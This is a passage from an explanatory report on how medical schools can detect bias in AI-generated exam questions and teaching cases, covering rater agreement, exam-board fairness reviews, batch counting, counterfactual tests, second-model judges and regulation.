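Consumers reported bias more than five times as often as physicians. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look first for biological explanations, while equity experts look for social and historical ones. Consumers may bring a wider range of experience, but they may also report bias out of caution when they lack the expertise to judge an answer. Nobody knows how many of the answers really were biased, so a high reporting rate could mean either better detection or more false alarms.

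The agreement figures are a bigger problem. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Any two physicians gave the same verdict on about 86.9% of answers, which sounds impressive. But two physicians who each picked 7.8% of the answers at random would agree almost as often. Both would report bias 0.6% of the time and both would report none 85.0% of the time, which adds up to 85.6%. Alpha divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

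(86.9 − 85.6) / (100 − 85.6) = 0.09

The physicians therefore agreed mainly because they seldom reported bias. They showed little tendency to flag the same answers. Pfohl and colleagues also report Randolph's kappa, which is fairly high for the same ratings (0.74) because it assumes that a random rater would report bias half the time. Quoting only this figure makes the physicians look far more consistent than they were.

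The wording of the questionnaire may also have affected what physicians reported. In an earlier round that used a draft version, at least one of three physicians reported bias in 121 answers to the same set of questions. In the final round, physicians reported bias 56 times in total, so they flagged at most 56 of the 238 answers. The researchers don't compare the two rounds, which may have differed in other ways, but a drop of more than half is a reason not to treat any one count as the true amount of bias.

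### False claims that most raters missed

The researchers also had five physicians and five equity experts rate Med-PaLM 2's answers to the nine race-based medicine questions that Omiye and colleagues had used. This is a better test of detection because some of the answers contained claims known to be false.

Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness. Only one of the five physicians and one of the five equity experts reported bias in that answer. Most raters also saw no bias in answers that recommended race-adjusted kidney calculators, even though newer ones without the adjustment were available. Raters did better with sound answers, and the equity experts all agreed that there was no bias in those that correctly rejected false premises about brain size, lung capacity and the genetic basis of race.

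Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may be less sensitive than they wanted and list fatigue as a possible cause. One physician rated 3,006 items. Physicians spent a median of 1.09 minutes on each item, and at that pace 3,006 items would take about 55 hours. The shortest time any physician spent on an item was three seconds.

Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-five chance of noticing a false claim like the one about skin, and that reviewers work independently. Three reviewers would all miss it 51% of the time, and ten would all miss it 11% of the time. If a school has three reviewers but acts only when at least two object, the claim gets through about 90% of the time. The number of objections a school requires can therefore matter as much as the number of reviewers.

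Raters also had trouble agreeing on when identity should matter. They read pairs of questions that differed only in a detail such as the person's race or location, and judged whether the ideal answers should differ. Alpha was 0.28 for the physicians and slightly below zero for the equity experts, so the equity experts agreed no more than chance would predict. An editor deciding whether a vignette needs to state a patient's race faces a similar task.

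### Recognising a patient's apparent ethnicity

People seem to agree much more on who a patient appears to be than on whether a text is biased. Andrew and Montalbano, who also had ChatGPT write vignettes about five genetic conditions, asked Microsoft's image generator for pictures of a "patient with" each condition and of a "standard patient with" it. They and three other medical educators judged each patient's ethnicity. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.7, compared with about 0.1 for the physicians and equity experts who judged bias in medical answers. The two tasks used different material, but the size of the gap suggests that identifying a patient's apparent group is easier than judging bias.

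The reviewers judged that 25% of the sickle cell patients looked to be of African descent with the first prompt, and that all of them did once the prompt included the word "standard". The share of cystic fibrosis patients who looked white rose from 62.5% to 87.5%. Nobody could have seen either change by looking at one picture, although each percentage comes from only a few pictures.

Agreement doesn't show that the judgements are correct, because an invented person has no real ancestry to check them against. The educators couldn't reliably tell Ashkenazi Jewish patients from other white patients by appearance, so the researchers left Tay-Sachs disease out of the comparison. Some pictures showed people with Tay-Sachs who were older than five, which the researchers considered clinically unrealistic. The researchers had set out to record ethnicity, so they hadn't planned for such errors.

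For the written vignettes, the researchers only had to tabulate the ethnicity stated in the text. They didn't ask the raters whether any picture or vignette was discriminatory. Their results are evidence that people can count patients fairly consistently, which is useful for finding a skew, but we can't tell from them whether the same people would have objected to the skew without being told to count.

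### A bias that family doctors noticed

Reviewers at Saarland University in Germany noticed a bias in AI-generated exam questions, though it concerned doctors, not patients. Vogt, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Can students identify AI?*, gave ChatGPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the full materials of a family medicine course and had them write 44 questions. Four experts reviewed 43 of these and rejected seven, leaving 36 of the original 44 (a loss of 18.2%). The experts made small corrections to these 36, and 119 fifth-year students answered 30 of them in a graded exam.

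The 18.2% of questions that the experts rejected needed major changes to their content or structure. The researchers don't report how many of these, if any, were discriminatory, so the figure doesn't measure bias.

During the review, however, the experts noticed that the models underestimated what family doctors can do. Some of the wrong answer options suggested sending the patient to another specialist for an abdominal ultrasound, which German family doctors commonly do themselves. Wrong options have to look plausible, so a student could easily conclude that such referrals are normal. Because the wording was presumably polite and the medicine was not absurd, a reviewer needed to know how family doctors work to see the problem.

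The researchers all worked in family medicine, so they were well placed to notice a slight against their own field. A panel of radiologists might have found the referral sensible. Similarly, a panel with no one who knows about sickle cell disease or life as a trans patient could approve a vignette that misrepresents either. The Saarland project didn't test this, and one observation from one course isn't enough to establish how often it happens.

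### Unfair exam questions that reviewers can't explain

Exam boards have a longer record of looking for unfairness, and they can compare reviewers' opinions with how candidates performed. Their main statistical tool is differential item functioning, which compares how equally able candidates from different groups perform on the same question. The questions studied aren't identified as machine-written, and the evidence concerns fairness to candidates, not the portrayal of patients. It is still relevant to whether experts can see a problem by reading a question.

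In *Using differential item functioning to evaluate potential bias*, Hope, Adamson and colleagues (2018) analysed 2,773 questions from a UK postgraduate exam in internal medicine. They tested each question for differences between men and women and between white and non-white UK graduates. Of the 5,546 tests, 217 were significant at the 1% level, while chance alone would produce about 55. Nearly all the differences were tiny, but eight questions had medium or large ones.

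The researchers gave these eight questions to ten clinicians, who included men and women, white and non-white doctors, and doctors trained inside and outside the UK. The clinicians worked separately and knew that each question had a statistical problem, but not which group it affected. None of them could offer a convincing explanation for any of the eight problems.

One interpretation is that a question can be unfair for reasons experts can't see. Another is that some of the eight weren't unfair, since none of the differences was significant under the strictest correction for the number of tests. The exam board withdrew all eight anyway. Hope and colleagues suggest a harder test in which examiners would receive a balanced set of questions and work out which ones had shown which kind of difference.

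Reviewers at the American Board of Emergency Medicine found more. *Beyond the Score* (Joldersma, Kraus and Gottlieb, 2026) describes a process the board introduced in 2018. After each exam, software flags questions on which matched groups of candidates performed differently. A panel then reviews these questions, with 10 to 15 emergency physicians of varied ethnicity, gender and location. The panel recommends deleting a question if even one member thinks it is biased for a reason unrelated to emergency medicine.

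Over eight years, the software flagged 597 of 3,736 questions. The panels recommended deleting 62, about half of them for racial bias and most of the rest for regional jargon or local ways of practising. Editors deleted 48. All 62 had already appeared in an exam, so the people who wrote and edited them had either missed the problem or thought it acceptable. No panellist saw a reason to delete the other 535 flagged questions. Many were probably false alarms, because the board deliberately set a low threshold for flagging.

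These two projects support using statistics to direct reviewers' attention, but neither reliably tests how well fairness panels find problems. Joldersma and colleagues don't report that a fairness panel had approved any of the 62 questions before the exam. The panels also saw only flagged questions, so we can't tell how many problems they would have found without the flags.

Research on test development gives another reason to doubt that reading a question is enough to detect bias. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, explain that experts normally review questions for fairness before field testing, and developers then check fairness again with data from real test-takers. In the studies they cite, the correlation between the difficulty experts predicted and the actual difficulty ranged from 0.10 or lower to 0.80, and it improved when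 experts saw the results of earlier tests. Experts who can't predict how hard a question is overall will probably find it even harder to predict whether one group will struggle with it more than another.

### Does fluent writing lower a reviewer's guard?

Generated text is often so polished that people can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. In the Cologne exam, students and physicians identified the origin correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. The Saarland students averaged 64%, though many said afterwards that AI questions were very easy to recognise. Vogt and colleagues warn that generated text can seem neutral and fair when it isn't.

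Reviewers may trust AI-generated text too much, but failing to identify a text's origin doesn't show that they do. Researchers could measure over-reliance by showing reviewers the same slanted vignette, attributed to a colleague in some cases and to a model in others. Neither German project did this. The Cologne experts didn't know which questions came from GPT-4o, so they had no chance to trust or distrust it. The nearest evidence is Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), which Andrew and Montalbano cite to support the claim that AI may increase human bias, but that work did not examine the review of teaching cases.

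Reviewers do reject fluent text when they can see a fault in it. The Saarland panel rejected seven questions, and the reviewers of the American family medicine clones judged 18 of 25 question texts implausible as first written. The Cologne team rejected both of GPT-4o's first attempts on two of the 24 topics. But these reviewers were mostly looking for clinical and structural faults, which they could check against their own knowledge or a set of writing rules, and a respectful description of a stereotyped patient doesn't break those rules.

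Fluency also isn't specific to AI. Pearson's page on pain was well written and hedged, and it passed human editorial review. If generated text makes the problem worse, the main reason may be volume, since a model can produce hundreds of polished drafts in the time a teacher needs to write a few. Reviewers then have to skip some drafts or read faster.

### Do more diverse panels detect more?

Among the consumers who rated Med-PaLM 2's answers, younger and Black participants reported bias more often than older and white participants. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for people aged 65 and over. The rate was 59% for Black participants and 37% for white participants, and this difference remained significant after Pfohl and colleagues accounted for age and gender. Men and women differed little. A panel of older white reviewers would therefore probably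 report bias far less often than a younger, mixed one.

If raters worked independently at the rates in the table, at least one member of a panel of three physicians would object to about 22% of the answers, compared with about 59% for a panel of one physician, one equity expert and one consumer. The mixed panel should catch more, but someone would have to look into objections to more than half of the answers, and nobody knows how many of those objections would be justified.

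Professional background also had inconsistent effects. Equity experts reported far more bias than physicians in the mixed set of 240 questions. Across the seven sets of questions designed to reveal bias, the two groups reported similar rates of bias, 12.6% for equity experts and 14.1% for physicians. On ordinary consumer health questions, physicians reported more bias than equity experts. At least on questions about American health inequalities, equity experts were more likely to object to answers that left out some groups or were inaccurate for them. A school that replaced its physicians with equity experts might therefore find different faults, but not more of them.

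The claim is weakest in cases with a known fault. A diverse group of clinicians reviewed the UK exam questions, and none could explain the differences. Four of five physicians and four of five equity experts missed the myth about skin thickness, so changing the ratio of physicians to equity experts wouldn't have helped. The physicians on the project came from family, general, internal and emergency medicine. A dermatologist might well have caught the myth, and a kidney specialist might have caught the outdated calculators.

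A diverse panel is still a sensible aim, because people more easily recognise misrepresentations of things they know at first hand, as the family doctors in Saarland did. But the existing comparisons between types of reviewer mostly count objections, without checking them against a list of known faults. They are good evidence that the choice of reviewers changes which objections a school hears, but much weaker evidence that any particular mix finds more of the discriminatory content present.

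## What review process would catch discriminatory content before it reaches students?

A school would need several checks, because different faults show up at different stages. A specialist who reads one question can catch a wrong drug, but only someone who reads dozens of cases together can see that the model nearly always makes the patient a man. Educators and researchers have proposed or used each of the six checks in the table, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on teaching material.

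| Check | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Who does it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving sources and templates | Old formulas, demeaning phrases, fixed wording that every case repeats | Details that the model invents | Course leader and a subject specialist | Hours at the start, and again after each change |
| Expert review of each item | Wrong answers, false claims, crude wording | Skew across cases | Specialists, ideally with people from the groups portrayed | Minutes for every item |
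| Batch review | Who appears with which disease or behaviour | A wrong answer in one item | One person with a spreadsheet | Dozens of test drafts per disease |
| Counterfactual test | Answers that change with the patient's identity | Faults that every version shares | Someone who can run the model, and a clinician | Several runs per item |
| Second model | Known phrases and stereotypes in large sets | Hard to predict | Software, and a person who reads what it flags | False alarms |
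| Statistics from a trial exam | Wrong answer keys, items unfair to some candidates | Stereotypes that all candidates accept | Exam statistician | Many candidates, who have by then seen the item |

Simulated patients need checks on both the script and the performance, since opposite biases in the two can cancel out.

### How often do people check for bias now?

Most research on generated teaching material doesn't assess bias. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* reviewed 72 studies, 62 of which evaluated their material. Experts judged clinical accuracy in 38 of those 62 studies, but only eight of the 62 (13%) assessed bias. Expert review was by far the most common evaluation method, usually with ten or fewer reviewers.

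Two other reviews give a similar picture. *Mapping Applications and Outcomes of Large-Language-Model-Generated Cases in Health Professions Education* (Kaya, Emekli and Kıyak, 2026) covered 23 studies, of which 14 formally evaluated the quality of the cases and seven reported bias. It counted anything that a study labelled as bias, so probably fewer than seven measured it. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and human-written questions across 15 studies. Its quality measures, chosen in advance, covered relevance, clarity, accuracy, wrong options, difficulty and how well a question separates strong from weak students. They did not include bias, so a model could have matched human writers on every measure while stereotyping patients throughout. The three reviews draw on some of the same literature,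 so their totals can't be added together.

A project at the University of St Andrews shows what ordinary quality control covers. In *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, Ahmed, Kerr and O'Malley (2025) describe using GPT-4 in January 2024 to write 220 questions for a Scottish graduate-entry medical course. The faculty members responsible for each part of the course reviewed its questions, accepting 49 unchanged and 103 after minor changes (69% in total) and rejecting the other 68 (31%). A panel of eight clinical and non-clinical staff then looked over all the questions chosen for the exams.

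The reviewers recorded a reason for each change or rejection. The categories were material beyond what students had learned, breaches of house style, questions that were "not sensible" (which included factual errors), and a catch-all for duplicates and questions that were too easy or off topic. There was no category for bias, although the reviewers caught other subtle faults, such as a question asking which diabetes drug UK medicines law requires first, when no such law exists. A stereotyped question that was accurate and well formatted would have met every recorded criterion, so the 69% doesn't measure how many questions were free of bias.

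### Rules for a single item

Exam boards have written much more specific rules about patients' identities. The best known are in the sixth edition of NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021), which NBME still offers. Writers may mention a characteristic such as ethnicity, occupation or disability if it is clinically relevant, makes the wrong options more plausible, supplies necessary context, helps candidates recognise a rare condition, or makes the exam as a whole more representative of real patients. The mention must not carry a negative stereotype.

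The guide's worked examples are more useful than the list, because they show how the decision depends on what the question asks:

- A man with known sickle cell disease has severe back pain and recently received opioids. NBME advises against calling him African American, since the diagnosis is already given and the label could reinforce a stereotype about drug seeking.
- A two-year-old has swollen hands and an enlarged spleen, and candidates need some clue to sickle cell disease. Here NBME would keep a mention of the family's background but suggests a population in which the disease is less well known, for instance from Turkey or Greece.
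- A woman has a cough and enlarged lymph nodes in the chest from sarcoidosis. NBME suggests leaving out that she is African American, because the disease is uncommon even in the group with the higher rate.
- A baby has Tay-Sachs disease. Without the family's ancestry the question would be unreasonably hard, so NBME would include it.

Another NBME rule covers patients who may be unreliable. Writers should avoid saying that a patient "claims" to drink one beer a night, because the candidate then has to guess whether he is lying. The rule is meant to keep questions clear, but it also removes a word that researchers on stigmatising language object to. A reviewer could just as easily apply it to patients' reports of pain.

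Other boards have followed NBME. The American Board of Radiology applies NBME's rules to its own exam items, according to its *Guidelines for sex and gender term usage* (2025). NBOME, which examines osteopathic physicians in the United States, gives its item writers and reviewers a guide to identifying stereotypes and using person-first language, such as "a man with diabetes" instead of "a diabetic". A school that wants something shorter can use NBME's one-page aid, *Incorporating Patient Characteristics in Test Items*.

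These rules suit generated items as well as human-written ones, but they have a gap that matters more when a model writes the drafts. A reviewer who sees only one item can't judge whether it improves representation across the exam. NBME would let a writer describe a woman with lactose intolerance as Native American to make the exam more representative, even though her symptoms are enough for the diagnosis. Whether that is a good decision depends on who the exam's other patients are and what conditions they have.

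### A bias audit in twelve steps

*Artificial Intelligence in Script Concordance Test Development* (Abouzeid and Sallam, 2026) gives medical teachers a twelve-step guide to making script concordance tests with AI, and Step 9 is a separate bias audit. A script concordance test measures reasoning under uncertainty. Candidates read a short case and a possible diagnosis or plan, then receive a new piece of information and mark how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the value of the plan, often on a scale from −2 to +2.

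The auditor checks that the set includes a balanced mix of patients and unusual presentations of disease, and that it avoids stereotyped associations. Abouzeid and Sallam give the example of a set in which heart disease mostly affects men. They suggest adding women, including some whose heart attacks have atypical symptoms. This would improve the set, but the auditor should also include women with ordinary chest pain, or students will learn that women's heart attacks are always unusual.

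Giving the audit its own step is a good sign, but the instructions lack detail. They don't specify how many cases to examine, what counts as balanced or who should do the audit. The sample prompt for this stage asks a model to create cardiology cases with balanced gender and diverse patients, but not to check existing cases. The only other safeguard is a line in the prompt template reminding users to verify the "absence of bias or stereotyping".

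The audit also comes late, at Step 9. In Steps 5 and 6, a panel of experts answers the test, and their answers become the scoring key. Stable scores need about 15 to 20 experts. If the auditor then changes a patient, the panel may have to answer that item again. Abouzeid and Sallam intend users to go back and forth between steps, but a school could save its panel some work by auditing the test before the experts answer it.

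The scoring method makes early auditing even more important. A student's credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose a case describes a man with fever and a rash, the proposed diagnosis is HIV, and the new information is that he is gay. If 15 experts choose +2, two choose +1 and one chooses 0, a student who answers +2 gets full credit and a student who answers 0 gets 0.07. If the experts have overestimated the strength of the clue, students get the most credit for making the same mistake.

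### How many cases does a batch review need?

Batch review can be simple, though it is hard to know how many cases to count. Someone generates a set of cases of one disease from the template, records each patient's sex, ethnicity, age, job and habits in a spreadsheet, and compares the totals with the standard the school has chosen.

Suppose 40% of real patients with a disease belong to a certain group, and the school wants to notice if the model's true rate is 60%. It uses the usual 5% significance level, so an unbiased model would trigger a false alarm about one time in twenty. It also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of noticing if the rate really is 60%. The standard formula combines a value for the significance level (1.96) with one for the power (0.84):

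n = [(1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.4)]² ≈ 47.1

The school therefore needs 48 cases. An unbiased model would put about 19 patients from the group in such a batch, and 26 or more would be a warning. The number falls quickly for a large skew and rises quickly for a small one:

| Real share | Model's true share | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 11 |
| 40% | 60% | 48 |
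| 40% | 50% | 191 |

If the school has no reliable figures for real patients, it can compare the model's cases with its own hand-written ones. It needs about 97 of each to detect the difference between 40% and 60%, because both shares are uncertain.

Few courses need 48 cases of one disease, but a school can generate 48 drafts just to test the template, count the patients and then discard the drafts. Each draft should come from a separate conversation, as it would in normal use, and nobody should edit the drafts before the count. If the result is bad, the school changes the template or assigns the patients itself, then counts a fresh batch.

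Bias is harder to detect for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of real patients, an unbiased model still has a 9% chance of leaving it out of a batch of 48 cases, so its absence is weak evidence of bias. Checking many characteristics also produces false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, an unbiased model has a 40% chance of failing at least one. A reviewer should treat a failed comparison as a reason to look more closely and, if the pattern matters, to count another batch.

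The spreadsheet should also record how each case portrays the patient. A set of cases can include the right number of Black patients and still show most of them with an addiction or a missed appointment. Recording whether anyone in the case doubts the patient would reveal a pattern that counting ethnicities would miss.

### Changing only the patient's identity

A counterfactual test is the most direct check on the model answer, because it shows whether the recommended treatment changes when only the patient's identity does. AI output varies from run to run, so the school should also rerun the unchanged version to measure that variation.

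Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, tried this with 1,273 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. They removed more than a third of the questions because they had no patient, depended on an image or might have a different answer for patients of another sex, race or income. They stripped identity details from the remaining 801 vignettes, had one model write a description of a patient's background, and had another work it into the text. Four people, two with medical training and two with experience in AI development, then checked that the clinical facts had not changed. Fewer than 100 of the 4,806 resulting versions needed manual edits.

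The gaps in GPT-4o's accuracy were much larger with the fuller descriptions than in an earlier dataset that changed only a word such as "male". The gap between men and women was 14.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 in the earlier dataset, and the gap between white and Black patients was 18.7 points, compared with 4.2.

Xiao and colleagues deliberately looked for descriptions that changed a smaller model's answers and revised those that didn't, so these larger gaps don't show how often a model would treat patients differently in ordinary use. A longer description can also change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to identity. Still, a school that changes only "white" to "Black" could easily pass a question whose answer would shift if the patient also had a low-paid job and needed an interpreter. Testing a few realistic backgrounds as well as the bare labels would be sensible.

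The experiment measured how models answer existing questions. For generated items, the same method can check the model's answer and explanation, but it can't detect whether the vignette itself is demeaning. If the patient "insists" that he is in pain and gets too little treatment in every version, comparing the versions will show no difference.

### Can a second model do the reading?

A second model could read thousands of drafts overnight and flag suspicious ones, but it is less clear whether its judgement would be any good. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models judge medical chatbots' answers to mental health questions. Among other things, the models checked whether each answer advised the patient to manage the symptoms at home, seek medical care, or get tests or see a specialist.

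On average, the judges agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.118 (as with Krippendorff's alpha, 0 means chance agreement). One pair gave the same verdict on whether an answer suggested tests or a specialist 97.6% of the time, but their kappa was zero because both nearly always chose "no". In another comparison, two judges' ratings of the same answers gave opposite, statistically significant results about which style of patient message led to more advice to seek care. A researcher who had used only one of those judges would have had no reason to doubt the result.

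Liu and colleagues recommend using several models as judges and publishing how well they agree. Their three judges were tiny by current standards, at 7 to 13 billion parameters, and weren't used to look for stereotypes in teaching cases. The leading models of late 2026 would probably agree more often, but agreement is weak reassurance when models share assumptions. The four models that had to guess a patient's sex all labelled every cardiology case male, so a panel of those four might well approve a cardiology course with no female patients.

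A better test is to plant known faults. The school taksome clean items, adds stereotypes or outdated claims to half of them, and counts how many of these the second model finds. Suppose it catches 80% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. In a set of 1,000 drafts with 50 faulty ones, it will flag 135, of which 40 are faulty. Reviewers who read only those 135 will save a lot of work but miss the ten faulty drafts among the other 865. A second model is therefore useful for deciding which drafts people read first, but letting it approve drafts by itself would be risky.

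### What a trial exam can reveal

Statistics from a trial exam are very useful for finding a wrong answer key. In an example from NBME, only 2% of candidates chose the option marked as correct, while 76% chose another single option, including 91% of the strongest candidates, so the key was almost certainly wrong. A similar pattern may appear if a model marks undertreatment as the correct answer, reviewers miss it, and students choose the proper treatment.

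Standard exam statistics are less helpful for detecting bias. Ahmed and colleagues put 50 of their generated questions into two practice exams with 50 human-written ones, and 142 students took them. The generated and human-written questions didn't differ significantly in difficulty or in how well they separated strong students from weak ones, but neither statistic measures how a question portrays its patient. A stereotype that helps everyone reach the expected answer will make the question look sound and easy.

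Differential item functioning can show whether a question is unfair to a group of candidates, but one medical school rarely has enough students to use it. At St Andrews, 84 students took the first-year exam. If half were men and half women, the share answering a question of medium difficulty correctly would have to differ by about 21 percentage points to be statistically significant, even without matching the students for ability. National boards can use the method well, but a single school would do better to ask students after the practice exam whether any patient seemed stereotyped, and to have someone read the answers.

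### One flawed question from source to exam

The checks are easier to compare on an invented example. A school's template asks for an exam question about a kidney stone and requires the patient's ethnicity and occupation. The prompt includes a real patient's record. The model writes:

"A 42-year-old Black man, who is unemployed, returns to the emergency department claiming 9/10 pain in his left side. A scan shows a kidney stone. What is the best treatment for his pain?"

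The model's answer is paracetamol tablets, and its explanation includes the claim that repeated visits suggest drug seeking. The usual first choice is an anti-inflammatory drug, which isn't an opioid, so the suspicion would be irrelevant even if it were justified.

An editor who approves the record beforehand has the best chance to remove "claiming", which came from the doctor's notes. She could also add that the man returned because the stone hadn't passed. An editor who approves the template could delete the occupation field, which would make the model less likely to describe anyone as unemployed. Both changes would also improve every later question.

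Suppose nobody makes them, and the next step is a batch of 48 test drafts. The patient is Black in 20 of them. Someone doubts the patient's pain in 14 of those 20 drafts and in three of the other 28. Each of these 17 drafts could describe a real visit, but together they show a clear pattern, which the editor can trace to the records in the prompt.

If the school skips the batch, the question goes to an emergency physician. She notices the wrong drug immediately because it contradicts her own practice. If she has NBME's rules in front of her, she would also delete the ethnicity, which candidates don't need, and change "claiming" to "with". Otherwise she may correct only the drug, since most reviewers are looking for clinical errors.

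A counterfactual test would catch the wrong drug choice only if the choice depends on who the patient is. If a white accountant gets the anti-inflammatory drug and the Black man gets paracetamol, the fault is obvious. But in the experiments on clinical notes, doubting language affected models' treatment choices more than demographic details did. If the accountant also "claims" to be in pain, he may get paracetamol too, and the test would miss the error. The tester would need a third version with neutral wording.

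A second model might flag "claiming" and "unemployed", but it might also flag a good question about a foundry worker whose stones come from dehydration at work. If these reviews miss the wrong drug, the trial exam should reveal it, because the strongest students will choose a different answer. If the physician has already corrected the drug, students will do well and the statistics will look excellent, so the question will enter the question bank still describing an unemployed Black man who "claims" to be in pain.

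It therefore makes sense to approve the sources and template, and count a test batch, before any specialist reads individual items, because changing the template can make her work on the old drafts useless.

### What do current guidance and law require?

Few binding rules apply to writing teaching cases. Exam boards such as NBME set rules for their own questions. In Britain, Ahmed and colleagues based their prompt on a shortened version of the style guide for the General Medical Council's licensing exam. The shortened guide included instructions to leave out patients' names and irrelevant details, but it didn't mention stereotypes. Medical device law in the United States and Europe covers software intended for diagnosing or treating patients, so it normally doesn't cover a tool that only writes practice cases.

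The Association of American Medical Colleges has concentrated on people's skills. Its framework, *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, describes what learners need to use AI safely, effectively and responsibly. A student with those skills may be better at spotting a stereotyped case, but the framework is not a procedure for approving material.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system used in education counts as high-risk if its purpose is to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive or watch for cheating in exams. The Act requires risk management, checks on training data, record-keeping and human oversight for such systems. Writing exam questions is not a listed purpose, so the high-risk rules probably don't apply when a teacher has a chatbot draft a question, edits it and marks the answers herself, even if the question is badly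 stereotyped. A simulated patient that also grades the student's interview is probably covered.

This distinction is reasonable, since a wrong grade can directly harm a particular student. But it leaves a gap, because a biased case may affect how hundreds of students later treat patients, and no student or patient could identify the decision that harmed them. Software that chooses each student's next question based on their earlier answers would be harder to classify, because it both generates content and evaluates learning.

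Researchers have proposed voluntary standards. Kaya and colleagues want bias assessment as a core part of quality control before learners see a case. The larger review proposes a minimum evaluation for generated cases that checks for biased or harmful content as well as accuracy, realism and educational fit. It also describes a framework by Olla and colleagues for nursing simulations, which assesses the prompt for inclusivity and the chatbot's performance for equity. Assessing the two separately suits simulated patients well. None of these proposals specifies how many cases to check or how much bias is acceptable.

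### Does review use up the time saved?

Six checks could take longer than writing the cases by hand, and teachers turn to AI because they are short of time. A school might then drop the checks or, perhaps worse, do them so quickly that they give false confidence.

There is very little evidence on this. Only six of the 62 evaluated studies in the larger review looked at practical matters such as time, cost or workload. The most relevant new figures come from a randomised trial with medical students in Greece, in which Bantidos, Dafli and colleagues (2026) compared two interactive heart cases. A five-person team spent a weekend day and two afternoons writing one. GPT-5 wrote the other, which took half a day, including two rounds of review by a professor of cardiology and a professor of emergency medicine.

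That is a large saving, but the researchers estimated the times afterwards and had only one case of each kind. Both professors had also worked on the hand-written case, so they already knew the subject and what they wanted. The time for the hand-written case included finding real heart tracings and scans. The review of the AI case covered its clinical sequence, answer options, feedback and images, but bias wasn't listed. The team also didn't keep the full conversation with ChatGPT, so if someone later found a stereotype in the case, it would be hard to trace which instruction had introduced it.

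Checking AI-generated teaching material even for ordinary errors can be a lot of work. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Creating Educational Material*, Nydahl, Krotsetis and colleagues (2026) surveyed German-speaking health professionals, mostly nurses, who make one-page teaching sheets for colleagues. Of the 63 who used AI for this, 50 said they almost always reviewed the output critically. More than half found factual errors or inaccuracies in at least four sheets out of ten. The errors included ambiguous wording, unsuitable images and invented references. The survey didn't list bias as an option, so it can't show whether anyone looked for it. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people may overstate how carefully they check.

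A rough calculation with invented times suggests that checks for bias may take less time than ordinary expert review. Suppose a teacher takes an hour to write a question, so 100 questions take 100 hours. If 69% of generated drafts are usable, as at St Andrews, the school needs 145 drafts to get 100 questions. At 20 minutes per draft, expert review takes 48 hours. Approving the sources and template, counting test batches, comparing counterfactual answers and reading flagged drafts might add 15 hours, for a total of 63. The school would lose time overall if expert review took more than about 35 minutes per draft, or about 41 minutes without the checks for bias.

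The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AI, because it assumes that human-written questions need no review. NBME tells writers to have a colleague read every item, and question banks and textbooks written by people contain many stereotypes. A school that counts the patients in its generated cases should also count those in its old cases, and it can use the same spreadsheet.

The work each check requires also grows differently with the number of questions. Approving a template and counting 48 drafts takes about as long for 50 questions as for 5,000, but expert review takes a hundred times longer for the larger set. The early checks therefore add relatively little work for a school that plans a large question bank, but they make little sense for a teacher who needs three cases by Friday. She could choose the patients herself, apply NBME's one-page aid and ask a colleague to read the result,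 or write the three cases by hand.
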